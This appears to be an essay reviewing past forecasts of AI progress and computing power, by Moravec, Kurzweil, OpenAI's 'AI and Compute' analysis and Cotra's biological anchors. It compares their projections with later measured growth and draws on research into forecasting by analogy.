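Moravec's hardware forecast is about right at the long-run rate of 1.5x a year that Genewein and colleagues report. Supercomputers matched the brain's processing power in the 2000s, when they passed 10^14 operations a second, but nobody knew how to build human-level AI with them.

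Training has also needed far more computation than Moravec's figure suggests. A brain performing 10^14 operations a second would perform about 10^23 in 30 years. OpenAI used roughly that much computation to train GPT-3 in 2020, and the model was well short of human ability. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 5,000 times the brain's total. Moravec foresaw that large computers would train programs and smaller machines would run copies, but he doubted that anyone would use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person. He therefore expected AI to arrive only once hardware was cheap. Developers instead train models on the largest computers they can build, because they can sell the same model to millions of customers.

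Moravec himself gave separate dates for cheap hardware and for human-level AI. In *Rise of the Robots* he expected computers of this power to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, more than 20 years after they became cheap. It is too early to test that forecast. People who quote only his hardware dates as dates for AI are treating growth in computing power as growth in AI capability.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

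Ray Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that computing would keep improving anyway, because integrated circuits were only the fifth technology to drive the trend, after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. He expected three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth. Big Think reported that he gave the same answer when critics objected that his forecasts depended on Moore's law.

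He also claimed that the growth was speeding up. From data on 49 famous machines, he found that computing per dollar had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century and every year by its end. His explanation was a feedback loop:

computing per dollar = a × knowledge

growth of knowledge = b × spending × computing per dollar

If spending is constant, these equations produce ordinary exponential growth. If spending also grows exponentially, the growth rate rises exponentially. Kurzweil fitted a curve of this kind to his data and extended it. He estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure, and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing around 2023.

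The next table compares his fitted curve with steady growth of 1.5x a year from the same starting point.

| | Kurzweil's curve | Growth of 1.5x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in computing per dollar, 2001–2026 | 25 million-fold | 25,000-fold |
| Doubling time in 2026 | 10.5 months | 20.5 months |
| One brain's worth of computing for $1,000 | about 2023 | about 2039 |

The last date depends on which calculations count. Kurzweil noted that the simple calculations in a neural network could be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones. If they are, steady growth reaches his target around 2027. But a defender who counts the cheaper calculations only because they make the date hold is changing the measure after the fact.

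Kurzweil's claim of accelerating growth fails either way. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the doubling time of AI chips' performance per dollar at 1.7 years since 2023, whereas his curve implied less than one year. He was right that computing per dollar could keep improving after transistors stopped getting cheaper, though the improvement has come mostly from flat silicon chips rather than the carbon nanotubes he favoured.

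Kurzweil called hardware a "necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level intelligence. He expected the software to come from copying the brain's design, eventually using robots the size of blood cells to scan it from inside. *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves, disputed this part of the forecast. They argued that a natural system gets harder to understand as research progresses, because each advance reveals more detail to explain. They called this the "complexity brake". They thought human-level software first required a scientific understanding of cognition, so they expected it to take much longer than Kurzweil did.

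Kurzweil replied that the brain could not be as complicated as they suggested, because the genome that specifies it compresses to about 50 million bytes. He argued that much of the brain's structure must therefore repeat a few basic patterns.

Research on chips supports the idea of a brake, since Bloom and colleagues found that each doubling took more effort than the last. In Kurzweil's equations, by contrast, a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of knowledge. But the industry kept the trend going by adding researchers, so rising difficulty does not by itself stop progress. Allen and Greaves's claim about cognition has held up less well, because developers built language models by training networks on text, with little understanding of how people think. The models' success doesn't support Kurzweil's route either, since they were not built by scanning brains.

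According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil has repeatedly forecast that AI will do everything a human can by 2029, and that by 2045 people will merge with it and multiply their intelligence a billionfold. The 2029 date no longer looks eccentric. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. If human-level AI does arrive in 2029, Kurzweil's date will have been right even though computing per dollar grew much more slowly than he projected.

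### OpenAI's "AI and Compute"

Moravec and Kurzweil tracked how much computing a fixed sum could buy, whereas OpenAI's 2018 analysis "AI and Compute" tracked how much developers used. The analysis, published online as *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, found that the training compute of the largest runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. OpenAI originally compared this with the 12-fold growth that an 18-month doubling time would have produced, as quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*.

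OpenAI attributed the growth mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. It warned that cost would eventually limit the trend, but thought growth could continue for several more years and that it would be a mistake to be confident it would end sooner.

The trend ended almost immediately. AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing system at the end of OpenAI's chart, remained the largest known training run for almost four years after October 2017. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would have grown about 12,000-fold in that time. By July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4, an extrapolation from AlphaGo Zero would have been about 50,000 times too high.

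The trend line was too steep partly because it ended at AlphaGo Zero, for which DeepMind used far more compute than was usual in 2017. Growth between that run and Grok 4 averages only 2.9x a year, but this figure understates the trend because it starts from the same outlier. Epoch AI estimates that compute for leading language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x, which means it doubles every 5.2 months. Over five years, doubling every 3.4 months produces more than 60 times as much growth as doubling every 5.2 months.

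Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, warned that compute growth at the rate OpenAI reported would soon become unaffordable. OpenAI estimated that hardware for the largest training runs cost single-digit millions of dollars. If the cost started at $5 million and chips delivered 1.5x more computing per dollar each year, compute growth of 11.5x a year would multiply the cost by 7.7 each year. In 2024 it would pass $1 trillion, OpenAI's figure for the world's yearly hardware budget.

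So spending had to grow more slowly. Epoch AI finds that training costs have risen 3.5x a year. Multiplying this by the 1.49x annual gain in chip performance per dollar gives 5.2x, close to the measured growth in compute. The early expansion was also easier. Until 2014, most large runs used one to eight GPUs, and developers could move to a hundred by buying more and writing software to coordinate them. Once a run fills a data centre, its developer needs a bigger one to expand further, and Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build.

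The current rate faces a similar limit. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. If the largest run grows 5x a year, its share of the supply doubles every year and would rise from 5% to 100% in a little over four years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* makes the same point about whole companies. Leading laboratories have grown faster than the world's supply by taking a larger share of it, but within a few years their growth may depend on the supply's growth. AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, the sum that OpenAI cited in 2018 as evidence that absolute limits were far away. Epoch AI still expects the main trends to continue through 2030.

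OpenAI later extended its data back to 1959 and found that the total computation used for selected AI results doubled every two years until 2012, about the pace of Moore's law. It saw little effect from the periods when AI research lost funding, though its early figures are accurate only to within about a factor of ten. Moravec, by contrast, wrote that AI programs had about 1 MIPS to work with from 1960 to 1990, while computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful, because researchers used the gains to buy cheaper machines. He was describing the speed of the computers that researchers typically used, not the total computation behind selected results. But his history shows why cheaper chips need not lead to more compute for AI.

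The roboticist Rodney Brooks warned against extending such trends without asking what sustained them. His example in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017) was the storage on Apple's iPod, which grew from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007. Ten more yearly doublings would have given a $400 iPod about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the top iPhone that year had only 256. Growth slowed because customers already had room for all their music, not because Apple had reached a physical limit.

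This criticism has held up, and it fits "AI and Compute" well, because financial limits rather than physical ones slowed that trend. Brooks's view of deep learning has not held up. He called its success an isolated event, 30 years in the making, and saw no law that would make such events recur regularly. There may be no such law, but AI has improved on many measures every year since 2017, so a forecast that year of a long pause would have been wrong.

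### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, combined these approaches to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. In her model, transformative AI becomes feasible once a developer can afford the compute needed to train it. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed, while cheaper hardware and larger budgets increase the amount a developer can afford.

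Cotra estimated the requirement from several biological quantities, or anchors. For some, she started from the brain's computing power and assumed that a system would have to learn tasks lasting anything from seconds to years. For another, she used the total computation in animal nervous systems throughout evolution. According to Epoch AI, she gave the anchors 90% of the weight and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low.

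In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra gives the original results as about a 15% chance by 2036 and a median of about 2050. In her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she said the estimates were "very much in flux" and asked readers not to circulate the charts widely.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) compared the model's inputs with measured growth. He used a review by John Crox, which tested Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model against Epoch AI's data. The expected growth in physical compute below is calculated from the other two figures.

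| Yearly growth | Expected | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | about 2.8x | 3.6x |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3x | 3.0x |
| Effective compute | 3.6x | 10.7x |

Algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the error on a logarithmic scale. Cotra relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's estimate that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell by a factor of 1.7 a year. She then assumed slower progress, because researchers could work directly on an image benchmark but could not yet test their methods on transformative AI. Matching AlexNet was also an easy target, and efficiency has risen faster on harder ones. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

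A simplified calculation shows how much the growth rate matters. Suppose effective compute has to grow by a factor of 10^12 from its 2020 level.

| Growth in effective compute | Year reached | Delay if the requirement is 1,000x higher |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6x a year | 2042 | 5 years |
| 10.7x a year | 2032 | 3 years |

Correcting the growth rate moves the forecast date by ten years, while a thousandfold error in estimating the brain's computing power moves it by three to five. With Epoch AI's growth rates, Crox's version of Davidson's model gave a date of 2030 instead of 2043. These measured rates are uncertain, since estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely and some gains may depend on growing compute.

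In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of research on AI risk, rejected the whole method of forecasting AI from the brain's computation. He began with an imaginary conversation in which Moravec defends his 1988 forecast. Yudkowsky doubted that the amount of computation the brain uses is a good guide to how much an AI needs, and he expected new methods whose effects could not be modeled as a steady rate of algorithmic progress. He thought AI would arrive before 2050, but did not offer a competing model with checkable rates.

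Alexander replies that the anchors hardly mattered, because keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain learning tasks of hours to days, leaves the forecast almost unchanged. He also sees no change of method since 2020 big enough to invalidate the model. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) argues that reasoning models, which use more computation when they answer a question, were such a change. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used about 100 times more than the last. One commenter replied that the extra computation used to answer questions soon costs more than hiring people, so it doesn't change the long-run trend much.

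According to the same critique, multiplying five rough estimates, each likely to be wrong by a factor of two, typically gives a result that is wrong by a factor of less than five, provided the errors are independent. The method fails if one of the numbers has no connection to the question. Its example is the evolution anchor, because nematode worms supply more than 90% of the anchor's computation and had no obvious part in producing human intelligence. This is a good objection to the anchor, but it doesn't explain the error in the forecast, which came mainly from a number that Cotra could have researched further.

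It also goes too far in declaring Cotra wrong and Yudkowsky right, because neither 2036 nor 2050 has arrived. But effective compute grew much faster than Cotra assumed, and by 2022 she had changed her median to 2040.

### Announcing the end too early

Forecasters have also been too pessimistic. Moravec recalled that in the mid-1970s, experienced engineers predicted an end to chip progress. The smallest features were about 3 micrometres wide, not much more than the wavelength of the light that printed them, and radiation was corrupting memory cells. Engineers overcame these problems with shorter wavelengths, better materials and new designs, some of which had been in research laboratories for years.

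Similar warnings appeared in 1996, when factories were approaching $1 billion each and feature sizes were approaching 0.1 micrometres. Some articles predicted that progress could continue for another decade. Clock speeds stalled about a decade later, but transistor counts kept growing. Moravec, by contrast, was too optimistic. He expected components based on quantum interference to begin replacing ordinary transistors towards the end of the following decade, and thought progress might accelerate.

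Carey's warning about AI compute did better because it was based on a budget. A forecaster can calculate when a cost will exceed the money available, but a list of unsolved engineering problems is weak evidence of whether engineers will solve them. A ceiling fitted to the data alone is even weaker evidence, and METR's next result exceeded the Wharton team's ceiling.

### Research on forecasting by analogy

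All four forecasts took the history of computing as their main guide. In *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007), Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong tested a more systematic way to use past cases. They gave experts descriptions of eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute and a takeover battle, and asked which of several decisions the parties had finally made.

Some experts simply gave their judgement. Others listed as many similar cases as they could, rated how similar each was, and matched each outcome to one of the possible decisions. An administrator then derived the forecast from those ratings, so the experts could not adjust it to fit a conclusion they already preferred.

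| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Unaided judgement | 32% |
| Structured analogies | 46% |
| Structured analogies, from experts with at least two analogies and direct experience of the closest | 60% |

Unaided experts did little better than chance. The highest score suggests that several analogies are better than one, but doesn't prove it, because Green and Armstrong did not randomly choose which experts knew of two cases. Experts who could think of several, and had lived through one, may have known more to begin with. Working together did not make the experts more accurate.

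These results apply only loosely to technology. The experts chose from a short list of decisions for each conflict, while a technology forecast has to give a rate and a date. Disputes are also common, so an expert can often find a finished one that closely resembles the new one, but nobody has a completed case of a technology that takes over part of its own research. The closest equivalent for technology is the hindcasting that Nagy and colleagues did across many products, although it tests formulas rather than people's judgement.

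Comparing the AI trend with similar past trends would still have helped in 2018. A forecaster extending the trend in "AI and Compute" could have listed component counts after 1965, clock speeds after 1995 and iPod storage after 2007. Within ten years of those dates, growth in component counts had slowed to half its earlier pace, and growth in clock speeds and iPod storage had almost stopped. To avoid choosing cases because of how they ended, the forecaster would have had to rate their similarity to the AI trend before looking up what happened, and to include trends that lasted, such as the fall in solar prices.
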